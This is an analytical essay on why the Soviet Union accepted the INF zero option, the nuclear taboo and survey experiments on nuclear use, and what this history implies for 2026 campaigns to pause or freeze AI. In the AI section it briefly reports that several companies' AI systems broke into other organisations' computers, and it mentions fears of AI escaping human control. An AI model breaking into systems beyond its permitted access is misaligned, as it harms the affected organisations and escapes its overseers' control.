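Soviet leaders had courted Western opinion for decades, and after Reykjavik Gorbachev told the Politburo to continue because Washington feared these efforts. Before 1983, Moscow had conceded nothing partly because it hoped protesters would stop the American missiles, but in 1987 concern for the same public gave Gorbachev a reason to concede. Western opinion alone therefore cannot explain the change, because Soviet aims had also changed. Earlier leaders had courted the Western public to divide NATO, while Gorbachev wanted its trust so that he could cut his forces and reform his country.

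The table compares what the four explanations can account for. The unequal cuts follow partly from the choice of zero, because any agreement on zero requires the side with more weapons to give up more.

| Explanation | Signing in 1987 | Zero, not a lower limit | Unequal cuts | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | Weak: the threat dated from 1983 | Strong: zero removed every one | Strong: a price worth paying | None |
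| Economic strain | Partial: pressure was growing | Weak: a limit also saved money | Partial: a step towards larger savings | Weak |
| New thinking | Partial: it needed Gorbachev in office | Partial: a step towards abolition | Strong | Strong |
| Western opinion | Strong for the February decision | Partial: Reagan had already made zero popular | Partial: generosity impressed people | Partial: openness did too |

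No single explanation fully accounts for the Soviet decision. The Pershing II and Gorbachev's new thinking would probably have led him to some agreement on intermediate-range missiles even without concern for Western opinion. But it might have come later, and Reagan's successor might not have offered the same terms.

### Could the West have withdrawn its offer?

After Gorbachev accepted zero, several Western officials wished NATO had never offered it. Thatcher wrote that she had supported the zero option "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". British defence officials had always thought NATO's strategy of flexible response needed medium-range missiles, whether or not the SS-20 existed. In his chapter for Gassert and colleagues, Oliver Barton explains that Britain publicly backed zero in 1982 while privately studying alternatives. It wanted to keep American goodwill because it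 relied on Washington to keep British nuclear weapons out of the talks.

The West German government worried about the second zero because, if all missiles with ranges above 500 km were eliminated, most of the land-based missiles left in Europe could hit only targets in or near the two German states. Wittner counts Kohl's government among the treaty's most hostile critics, while the National Security Archive describes Kohl as the leader most in favour of the second zero by June. In his coalition, many Christian Democrats opposed it and the Free Democrats favoured it, and he did not accept it until early June. Reagan wrote that he had privately asked Kohl to give up the Pershing IAs as well, so both this request and fear of protest contributed to Kohl's change of mind in August.

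In Washington, Pentagon officials proposed converting Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles for the West Germans. Caspar Weinberger wanted to keep some medium-range missiles with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him. The Conservative Caucus, a pressure group, called the treaty "appeasement", and Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, accused Reagan of forcing it on the allies. The Senate still approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988.

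Shultz thought that going back on zero would have been "political dynamite", because Western governments had defended it throughout the quarrel over deployment. After Reykjavik, the administration retreated from its offers on long-range weapons but not from its offer on medium-range missiles in Europe, which supports his view. Reagan's May 1987 instructions for the long-range talks revived limits within the overall total that the Soviets thought he had dropped, and shortened the period for which both sides would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty. Reagan wanted deep cuts in both kinds of weapon, so his convictions alone do not explain the difference. But long-range weapons mattered more to American security, and the dispute over SDI complicated those talks, so the public defence of zero was not the only cause either.

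No Western leader had spent years promising the second zero, and the Americans were slower to accept it. Shultz had no instructions to accept it in April, and NATO debated it for two months. NATO then agreed, probably because the alternative was to match the Soviet missiles with new ones, and few European governments wanted another fight over deployment. The antinuclear public had thus made it politically difficult either to refuse the second zero or to deploy new missiles. It could do so only because a Soviet leader had said yes and Reagan did not want an excuse to say no.

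### The end of the treaty

The treaty lasted 32 years. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating it by developing a new missile, and Russia denied the charge. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. NATO's European members backed the American accusation unenthusiastically. American and Russian planners had also come to resent that the treaty left China free to build the missiles they had given up.

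Gassert and colleagues describe the public outcry as short-lived, with Europeans far more worried about global warming, migration and wars in the Middle East. There were no protests on the scale of 1983. Large protests might not have saved the treaty, since the Russian missile already existed, but Western governments suffered little political damage at home for letting the treaty end.

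## Public revulsion and the non-use of nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945, a restraint that has outlasted the INF Treaty. Wittner credits the disarmament movement with preventing nuclear war, which would be a far greater achievement than any treaty. This claim is harder to test than claims about treaties, because leaders had several reasons not to use nuclear weapons and seldom recorded which one mattered most.

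The political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes the most detailed case that public revulsion is one reason nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. She argues that a nuclear taboo has developed since then, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong and out of the question. By this definition, a leader who holds back only because he fears retaliation is not observing a taboo.

### How the bomb acquired a stigma

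Tannenwald (2005) points out in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that there was no taboo on using nuclear weapons at first. About 86 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings just after the war, and the US Air Force planned to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities in the next war. People could have come to see the bomb as an ordinary weapon, or classed it with poison gas, which Roosevelt had publicly condemned as inhumane.

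In Tannenwald's account, the bomb was first set apart from conventional weapons. Truman kept it under civilian control, and in 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to cover atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons. Campaigners and diplomats then attached a stigma to the category. In 1950 a communist-led organisation launched the Stockholm petition, which called for a ban on the bomb and reportedly gained 500 million signatures. Protests against testing later led people to think of nuclear weapons as poisons as well as explosives, and from 1961 non-aligned states passed UN resolutions calling for a ban on their use.

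The stigma then reached leaders, who at first resented it. Eisenhower's administration tried to make nuclear weapons acceptable by including small ones in its war plans and telling the public that they were like other weapons. In 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready to accept their use in local wars. He feared that the United States would look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". Some of his successors shared the revulsion. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that using nuclear weapons would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain".

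Finally, leaders stopped considering some options. By the 1970s, American officials could hardly imagine using nuclear weapons in a limited war, though planners in the 1950s had expected to.

Tannenwald attributes the nuclear taboo to protest, but also to Soviet propaganda, the superpower stalemate and the habit of non-use that each crisis reinforced. She thinks the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. In an earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), she calls the taboo necessary to explain the record of non-use but does not claim that it explains most of it.

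### Eisenhower and Dulles against the "tabu"

On 11 February 1953, weeks after taking office with the Korean War in stalemate, Eisenhower suggested using tactical atomic weapons around Kaesong, where Communist troops had filled an area the armistice negotiators had made neutral. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records Dulles discussing "the moral problem" and Soviet success in setting atomic weapons apart from others. He wanted to break down this "false distinction". Eisenhower added that the United States might ask allies who objected to atomic weapons for three or more extra divisions instead.

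On 31 March Deane Malott, a civilian adviser to the council, argued for using a couple of atomic weapons in Korea. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the allies expected to be the battleground in an atomic war. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), he and Dulles agreed that "somehow or other" they had to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using one for the present.

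That autumn a new policy paper directed the government to consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Smith (1953) reported in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* that the State and Defense Departments could not agree on what the sentence meant.

These records are good evidence that moral feeling against nuclear weapons constrained Eisenhower and Dulles, who did not share it, but poor evidence that mass protest influenced them. They date from the lull between the first two waves of protest, when there had been little recent mass pressure apart from the Stockholm petition. Dulles blamed this feeling on Soviet diplomacy, while Eisenhower worried about Europeans who feared for their own cities. The protests after 1954 strengthened an inhibition that already existed.

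### Other reasons to hold back

Deterrence is the most familiar explanation for non-use, and it explains the superpowers' restraint well once each could destroy the other. Later in the 1950s, Dulles himself doubted whether the United States could survive the massive use of nuclear weapons, according to a National Security Archive record. Deterrence is a weaker explanation for wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam, Iraq, or Argentina in the Falklands War. Its defenders can answer that some of these countries had nuclear-armed friends, which is a good answer for Vietnam but a weak one for Iraq in 1991.

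A second explanation is that the weapons were seldom useful. Soldiers who are spread out and dug in make poor targets, and an army cannot easily occupy ground it has contaminated. There were exceptions. In a study of Korean targets, Rumbaugh, Green and colleagues (2012) calculated that a single bomb could have destroyed a Chinese army at Taechon as a fighting force on the night of 25 November 1950. Their calculation relied on hindsight, because they rated the intelligence about the army's position as poor.

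The political scientist T. V. Paul offers a third explanation in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He thinks leaders held back largely because using the bomb would have damaged their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. Each decision not to use it then made the next easier to justify. He calls this a tradition because nuclear states have never accepted an absolute prohibition, and several still reserve the right to strike first. Scott Sagan, a nuclear weapons specialist at Stanford, also prefers the word "tradition" and stresses prudence.

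Paul's and Tannenwald's accounts are more alike than their terms suggest. A country loses its reputation by using nuclear weapons only if others think their use is especially bad, so Paul's account also needs something like a taboo among onlookers. If Paul is right, a leader who expected to escape blame might use the bomb, but one who had absorbed the taboo Tannenwald describes would still refuse.

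### Testing the explanations on Korea

The American records of spring 1953 allow a comparison, because officials discussed atomic weapons frankly and at length.

| Explanation | What the records should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fear of Soviet retaliation keeps atomic weapons out of the plans | Generals fear retaliation, but the Joint Chiefs still want the weapons if the war spreads |
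| Military uselessness | Interest ends when experts report poor targets | Experts doubt the targets inside Korea, but not those outside it |
| Reputation and precedent | Officials weigh allied anger and later use by others against the gains | They do so repeatedly |
| A taboo among leaders | Someone rejects an attack as wrong even if it would succeed | Nobody does so in these discussions |
| A taboo among other people | Leaders complain of a moral feeling they do not share | Eisenhower and Dulles do |

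In late March, General J. Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, made the military case against using atomic weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records his view that the enemy was too well dug in along 150 miles of front. Recent tests had shown that men in deep trenches could survive close to an explosion. American forces were better targets, he said, because they depended on the ports of Pusan and Inchon. Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, said there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to atomic weapons and that the question was whether the advantages outweighed the costs. Both men discussed atomic weapons as a risky option, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo among leaders.

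The State Department's *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), a staff paper of 2 April, listed arguments for and against using atomic weapons. Its military objections included the precedent, the drain on the American stockpile, and the danger that an indecisive attack would make the bomb look less frightening. Its political objections were that allies might think the weapons ineffective, unnecessary or likely to widen the war. It listed no moral objection. The rules on chemical weapons were stricter. The paper noted that American forces could use them only in retaliation, but could use atomic weapons first, with the president's approval, to avoid a military disaster.

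Eisenhower kept returning to the idea. On 6 May he asked whether four North Korean airfields would make a good test of the bomb, which he now considered "simply another weapon in our arsenal". General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that they would, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 143d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953).

A week later the Joint Chiefs reported that no operation outside Korea could work well without atomic weapons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, expected that European alliances might temporarily "fall to pieces" but thought the allies would forgive much if victory came quickly. On 20 May the council adopted the Joint Chiefs' plan as a general guide in case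 the armistice talks failed, but the talks succeeded that July.

The plan shows that Eisenhower's government was prepared to use atomic weapons if the Korean War went on, which counts against the strongest version of the taboo argument. Other people's revulsion had made the weapons harder to use but had not ruled them out. Concern for reputation best explains the government's hesitation, though the shortage of targets in Korea also contributed. Nobody can know whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

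### Vietnam and the Gulf

The Vietnam War is better evidence for the taboo, because by then some leaders shared it. Rusk and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, both indicated that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, began planning for the possible use of nuclear weapons in case his troops at the besieged base of Khe Sanh faced defeat. President Johnson had the planning stopped. Westmoreland later wrote that Washington feared the press would find out.

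Explanations other than public revulsion also fit the non-use of nuclear weapons. In 1967 four scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little against small groups of soldiers under forest cover. They warned that American bases would be excellent targets if the Soviet Union or China supplied the enemy with similar weapons.

Bundy, who stayed on as Johnson's national security adviser until 1966, gave more weight to the public. *The Power of Protest* quotes his view that no president who used the bomb could hope for "understanding and support from his own countrymen". Officials had expected more support before the movement grew. NSC 68, an American strategy paper of 1950 quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while opinion in Western Europe would be more doubtful. If officials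 came to fear opinion at home between 1950 and the mid-1960s, the campaign against testing is a likely cause. But Bundy was looking back, and Vietnam threatened the United States far less than the Soviet Union did.

Richard Nixon gave a similar reason for his restraint, though he grouped the bomb with attacks on North Vietnam's dikes, which nobody called taboo. On 25 April 1972 he told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb. Kissinger answered that this "would just be too much". Tannenwald thinks that Nixon was bluffing and that both men knew other people's beliefs constrained them. The crowds that worried Nixon were also protesting the war as a whole, so the antinuclear movement accounts for only part of the effect.

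The nuclear taboo did not make the war in Vietnam less destructive. The United States dropped conventional bombs there with the combined explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs. Tannenwald suggests that a stigma on one kind of weapon can draw attention away from the harm done by others.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally likely to use them on its behalf. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his memoirs that Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked him for a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, which he ordered. It found that seriously damaging a single armoured division in the desert would take many small nuclear weapons. Powell disliked the result and had the study destroyed. President George H. W. Bush had privately decided against nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons, although his secretary of state left the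 Iraqis uncertain about this.

Fear of nuclear retaliation does not explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the Gulf War, but the taboo, a lack of military need, or both could. American forces expected to win without nuclear weapons, and their ground campaign lasted 100 hours. Tannenwald finds evidence of the taboo in how people talked about the war, for example in the phrase "only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons". There were no large antinuclear protests at the time, so any public influence came through attitudes that officials had acquired earlier.

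### Would the public object?

Survey experiments have cast doubt on how strongly ordinary people hold the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of an invented crisis, so that any difference between the groups' answers comes from the detail they changed.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) presented Americans with a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The president could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. That share rose to about two-fifths when the conventional attack's chance of success fell to 70 per cent, and to about half when it fell to 45 per cent.

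Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), describing an early version of the study, explained that people who hold a taboo should not change their minds when breaking it becomes more useful. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), most of those who still preferred conventional missiles cited the danger of setting a precedent. This concern is closer to Paul's argument than to Tannenwald's.

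In 2017 Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a harsher test, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American lives, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing Mashhad, its second-largest city.

| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents who preferred it to the march on Tehran |
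|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

About 59 per cent said they would approve of the nuclear attack if the president ordered it, whichever death toll they had read. The 11-point gap in support between the conventional and nuclear attacks suggests some specific aversion to nuclear weapons, but it is far too small to indicate a taboo. The respondents' willingness to kill 100,000 civilians by any means is more disturbing.

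Later studies found the same pattern in other countries. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found in 2022 that British, French and Israeli respondents did not reject nuclear use outright. In Schwartz's experiments in the United States and India, people supported a nuclear attack by an allied or partner country about as much as one by their own. He reported in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent approved of nuclear use by foreign countries. This weakens the idea that a leader who used nuclear weapons would face far more outrage abroad than at home, although the experiments covered only two countries.

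None of Schwartz's imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so his respondents had less reason to fear retaliation. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found much stronger aversion to nuclear use in Russia when they asked about a war with NATO, which could strike back.

Survey answers also depend on what people are asked and told. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in 2020 and found that support fell when they also asked about the ethics and law of killing civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in 2021 that people became less willing to approve a nuclear strike after reading more about what it would do to its victims. Campaigners had spent decades publicising those effects, so this is indirect evidence that their message can reduce support for a strike, at least among people who have just heard it.

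Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictitious scenarios remove the political stakes of a real decision. They instead used Donald Trump's remarks about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign, so respondents had to judge a real candidate. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review essay on non-use, calls the survey evidence "impressive, if contested" and its theory weak. The experiments also measure only the reaction to a few paragraphs of text, so they cannot show how people would feel after weeks of photographs of burned children, which is the reaction a president would have to face.

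### Leaders and the public

A taboo could still restrain governments even if the public would break it. Leaders spend years hearing about the effects of nuclear weapons and have to defend their decisions to allies and courts as well as voters. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of American war games from 1958 to 1972 found that the officials and experts who played were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Leaders may also overestimate the public's horror. If Bundy believed that Americans would never forgive the use of the bomb, that belief restrained him even if he was wrong.

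Those who doubt the taboo reply that cautious players may have feared escalation instead. They also point out that voters can remove a leader's inhibitions as well as reinforce them. If three in five Americans would approve an attack once the president had ordered it, an angry president would have little to fear at home. No leader since 1945 has clearly faced the choice in the Iran experiment, where a nuclear attack promised to save thousands of the leader's own soldiers with no danger of retaliation. Leaders have seldom had to obey the taboo against their own interest, so it may be weaker than it looks.

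Tannenwald argues that prohibitions grow in stages, as fewer and fewer exceptions count as legitimate. That is a fair description of American policy between 1953 and 1991. It leaves open how leaders would act if they thought their country's survival was at stake, which is when most nuclear states still plan to use the weapons.

### How much protest can claim

Protest can explain a small part of why nuclear weapons were not used. From the 1960s onwards, fear of retaliation would probably have been enough to prevent their use between nuclear-armed enemies. During the Korean War, before the mass movement existed, officials were responding to the memory of Hiroshima, Soviet diplomacy and frightened allies. The case for the influence of protest is strongest in Vietnam, where it probably helped make nuclear weapons politically unusable in a war that offered few good targets for them. By 1991 its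 influence was at most indirect.

Historians have not found a leader who decided on a nuclear attack and then gave it up because of protesters. The movement probably made leaders somewhat less likely to take the already rare decision to use nuclear weapons, by keeping the weapons' effects in public view and persuading officials that voters would not forgive their use. Wittner's claim that it prevented nuclear war goes well beyond this evidence. The surveys suggest that fear of voters would not reliably restrain a leader today who wanted to attack an enemy that could not strike back. Restraint would then depend more on the leader's advisers and allies than on public opinion.

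## What the record implies for AI risk campaigns

In 2026 Americans who fear artificial intelligence (AI) took the Nuclear Freeze as their model. Some fear for their jobs or their electricity bills, and others fear that AI systems will escape human control. The fear of losing control is common inside the industry. The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. If AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that mattered during the Cold War, the history of that period can help readers judge whether a campaign like the Freeze would change what governments and companies do, though not how dangerous AI is.

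### The campaigns of 2026

The campaign closest to the Freeze is Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that on 20 October it organised walkouts in 50 American cities and college campuses, calling for a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. In Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organisers write that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". This skips much of the history. In the 17 months after the rally, Soviet leaders came to fear a surprise attack and the first new American missiles reached Europe. The treaty that removed those missiles came four years later.

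PauseAI, which began in 2023, wants an international pause. Its *Theory of Change* argues that companies and countries race because the winner could gain so much, and that politicians who understood the danger might still refuse to slow their own country down. PauseAI says it has organised in more than 15 countries on $600,000 in total. A third group, Stop the AI Race, joined Irreplaceable's walkout, and one of its organisers spoke outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

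In November four organisations, including Irreplaceable's education fund and the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in a San Francisco court. According to Common Dreams, they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community at large) by building AI systems that could escape human control. They want the court to stop the companies from developing and releasing new AI models.

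AI companies' own employees have asked for less. In July, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government for the means to slow AI down if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The Free Beacon later put the number of signatories in the thousands.

Few people have marched over the risks of AI so far. PauseAI UK describes a march past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies as the largest protest yet that was only about those risks. The essay *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* complains that even people who work on AI safety have been slow to commit to a planned march on Washington.

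| Event | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Freeze rally, New York, June 1982 | 750,000 to 1 million |
| March for AI Safety, London, February 2026 | About 300 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | 1,134 signatures at launch |
| Walkout at OpenAI's office, San Francisco, October 2026 | About two dozen |
| Planned march on Washington about AI | A little over 1,000 pledges |

Even if a thousand people had turned out in each of the 50 places in Irreplaceable's 20 October walkout, the total would have been a fifteenth of the lower estimate for the Central Park rally. But the rally took place 26 months after Randall Forsberg published her Call, while the walkout came about two months after Irreplaceable's launch. Seven months after the Call, the Freeze was still a ballot question in three districts of western Massachusetts. Irreplaceable will reach the 26-month mark in October 2028, just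 before a presidential election.

### What governments and companies have done

On 29 September the leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, found no new laws and no real enforcement two months later.

The United States and China have reached limited agreement on AI. At a Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans always involved in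 military decisions that use AI. He also said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. We have only the American account of the agreement, which, as Bessent described it, limits military uses of AI but doesn't stop companies from making AI more powerful.

The companies' leaders have asked for more than governments have offered. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and to let the government block the training or release of dangerous models. Hours later, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. But Amodei doesn't want a freeze. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training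 company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Anthropic has also held back its own work a little. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January.

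Protesters deserve little credit for this. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September, three weeks before the walkout. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each admitted that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents, and alarm among the companies' own staff, explain the timing better than a protest by a few hundred people does. Amodei denied that any incident had caused Anthropic's delay, but the incidents had made caution easier to defend.

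The order of events also fits David Meyer's theory that dissenting experts make worry respectable before mass protests begin. In 1957, 2,000 scientists petitioned against nuclear tests, a year before the first big marches to Aldermaston. If AI follows the same path, the employees' letter may be an early stage of a mass movement. But the dispute could also stay among specialists, as most such disputes do.

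### The argument over the Freeze as a model

In *Freeze AI!*, published in *The Nation*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues for copying the Freeze. He says Forsberg succeeded because her demand was simple, ambitious and binding on both sides, so people without technical degrees could judge it. He stresses that the coalition was wide, from radical pacifists to retired admirals and people who wanted a balanced budget. He also notes that the first freeze proposition won 59 per cent of the vote in districts that Reagan carried.

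This evidence shows that a freeze can be popular, but not that popularity was enough. In one poll, opinion roughly reversed when people heard that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead, and the House of Representatives approved money for the MX missile weeks after endorsing a freeze.

*Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026), published in *National Review*, responds to a Semafor report of 30 November on a new campaign to freeze AI. It revives the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer was judging the freeze as policy, and the superpowers never tried one. But the campaign pushed Reagan into announcing his START proposal early, and Democrats who were courting it helped to cut the MX. So a demand can be poor strategy and still make a government offer something better. This record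 is more encouraging for campaigners who would settle for slower and safer development than for those who want an actual freeze.

The Free Beacon argues against a pause on other grounds. It notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers and that there are now nine, and it credits American promises of protection far more than the treaty with stopping allies from building the bomb. The increase is weaker evidence against the treaty than it looks, because Israel had probably built its first weapon before the treaty took effect, and in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. The point about American protection is stronger, because nobody has suggested what Washington could offer other countries in exchange for not building powerful AI.

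The magazine also thinks a pause comes too late, because some companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese hackers have already used one against Taiwanese government websites. Its last objection is that a pause in America alone would be unilateral disarmament. This is aimed at Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose bill would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States.

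### A demand both rivals can accept and check

The most serious charge against campaigners who borrow the Freeze's name is unilateral disarmament, because the Freeze's main advantage over Britain's CND was that it asked both superpowers to stop. Irreplaceable addresses its demand to Congress, and the five companies in the lawsuit are all American. PauseAI's demand is closer to the Freeze's. Sanders has also called for cooperation with China, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes a conservative group, Humans First, whose "America First" platform treats foreign countries as competitors to shut out.

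An American AI freeze could still be the first step towards a mutual one, as the Soviet halt to nuclear testing was in 1958. That halt worked because American and British leaders were already looking for a way to stop testing too. When Gorbachev stopped testing in 1985, Reagan did not follow, and the Soviet Union resumed.

A mutual limit also needs something inspectors can check. The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that aircraft could detect from outside a country. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the training of the largest models, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. American lawmakers are negotiating over a proposal to track Nvidia's AI chips after they are sold abroad. The proposal is meant to enforce export controls, but tracking could also help inspectors count the chips.

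Inspectors would find it harder to learn what the chips were computing, and a finished model is much easier to copy than a missile. A treaty limited to large training runs would therefore leave out smaller and downloadable models, much as the test ban left out underground tests. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, objects to Amodei's proposals because he thinks large companies could afford to comply with them and the makers of small models could not.

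The test ban is the only case here in which governments reached agreement by dropping the part they could not verify. The INF Treaty suggests that technical obstacles may matter less than they seem, because in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections it had refused 25 years earlier. Verification equipment had improved, but Soviet leaders' goals had changed more.

### Harm that people notice

Parents in the 1950s learned that strontium-90 was in milk and in their children's teeth. In the 1980s, people who lived near the new missile bases thought they had become targets. The AI incidents of 2026 happened inside company computers, and most people only read about them. Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email could be the beginning of something much worse (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). If such failures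 become frequent and people can trace them to AI, they could make people feel personally at risk, as fallout did.

For now, people notice data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what chatbots say to children. Protesters outside OpenAI carried signs about data centres and water, and Irreplaceable puts these grievances beside the risk of extinction. Public opinion is hardening against AI. According to The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, Gallup found that 47 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024.

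A campaign built on visible harms may win only the removal of those harms. After the test ban, milk became safer, but weapons development continued through underground tests. When suburban residents near Boston and Chicago protested, the Army moved its interceptor missiles elsewhere. An AI company could likewise pay for its own electricity, protect children better and build its data centres in another state without slowing the development of more powerful models. Unlike the Army with its missile sites, companies need a great many data centres, so enough local refusals could slow the whole industry, though no Cold War case tests this.

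People also need to believe that protest can work. The Contrarian article from the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people understand public issues, argues that describing AI as unstoppable weakens the demand for rules. Wittner gives a similar reason for the collapse of the first antinuclear wave around 1950, when disarmament had come to look hopeless. The quotations on Irreplaceable's walkout page may bring some people onto the streets but persuade others that nothing can be done. One is from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years.

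### Allies in office

The campaigns have more support in Congress than they had a year ago. Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill in January that would ban AI systems that surpass human abilities and pause other advanced work until rules are in place. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. According to The Business Times, sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections made safety laws more likely. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group Guardrails Action had warned candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to regulation.

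Politicians who agree with campaigners still need public support to act. PauseAI recalls a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but said she could not act without it. This fits Marco Giugni's indirect model, in which campaigns influence policy by first changing public opinion.

The Freeze's majority in the House of Representatives achieved little in the 1980s because the campaign had neither the Senate nor the president. Conservative opposition was much more effective against the plan for MX shelters in Utah and Nevada, because Reagan did not want to fight Senator Laxalt or the Mormon Church. If that one case is a guide, a few Republican senators with data centres in their states would help the AI campaigns more than another dozen progressives. Humans First may reach such senators more easily than Irreplaceable can, though its platform is less suited to a deal with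 China.

The leaders of AI companies are the strangest allies of AI risk campaigns. The famous supporters of the Freeze had already left government, whereas Amodei and Altman still run the companies that the new rules would bind. Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. He may be partly right about the plan's effects, but Amodei also wants the government to have the power to stop his own company, which would be an odd request from someone seeking a monopoly.

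The campaigns' organisers disagree about how to use such insiders. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a field that has mostly worked behind the scenes, and activists who want to copy the climate movement instead. It also reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to an activist, and that Stop AI and PauseAI then condemned violence. An actual attack could quickly drive away the middle-of-the-road voters Forsberg thought essential.

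### Customers and investors instead of a military budget

Missile makers had one customer, the government, and Congress could refuse to pay. That power is the most convincing explanation of how protest influenced Reagan. AI companies get their money from investors and customers instead. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares to the public in November without needing Congress to act. Legislators can regulate AI, but they can't stop it by doing nothing, which is often the easiest thing to get them to do.

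A freeze on AI would also take something away from many voters, at least at first, whereas Forsberg could promise that a nuclear freeze would save money. Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, and some experts quoted in The Contrarian think the United States would already have been in a recession without the industry's spending.

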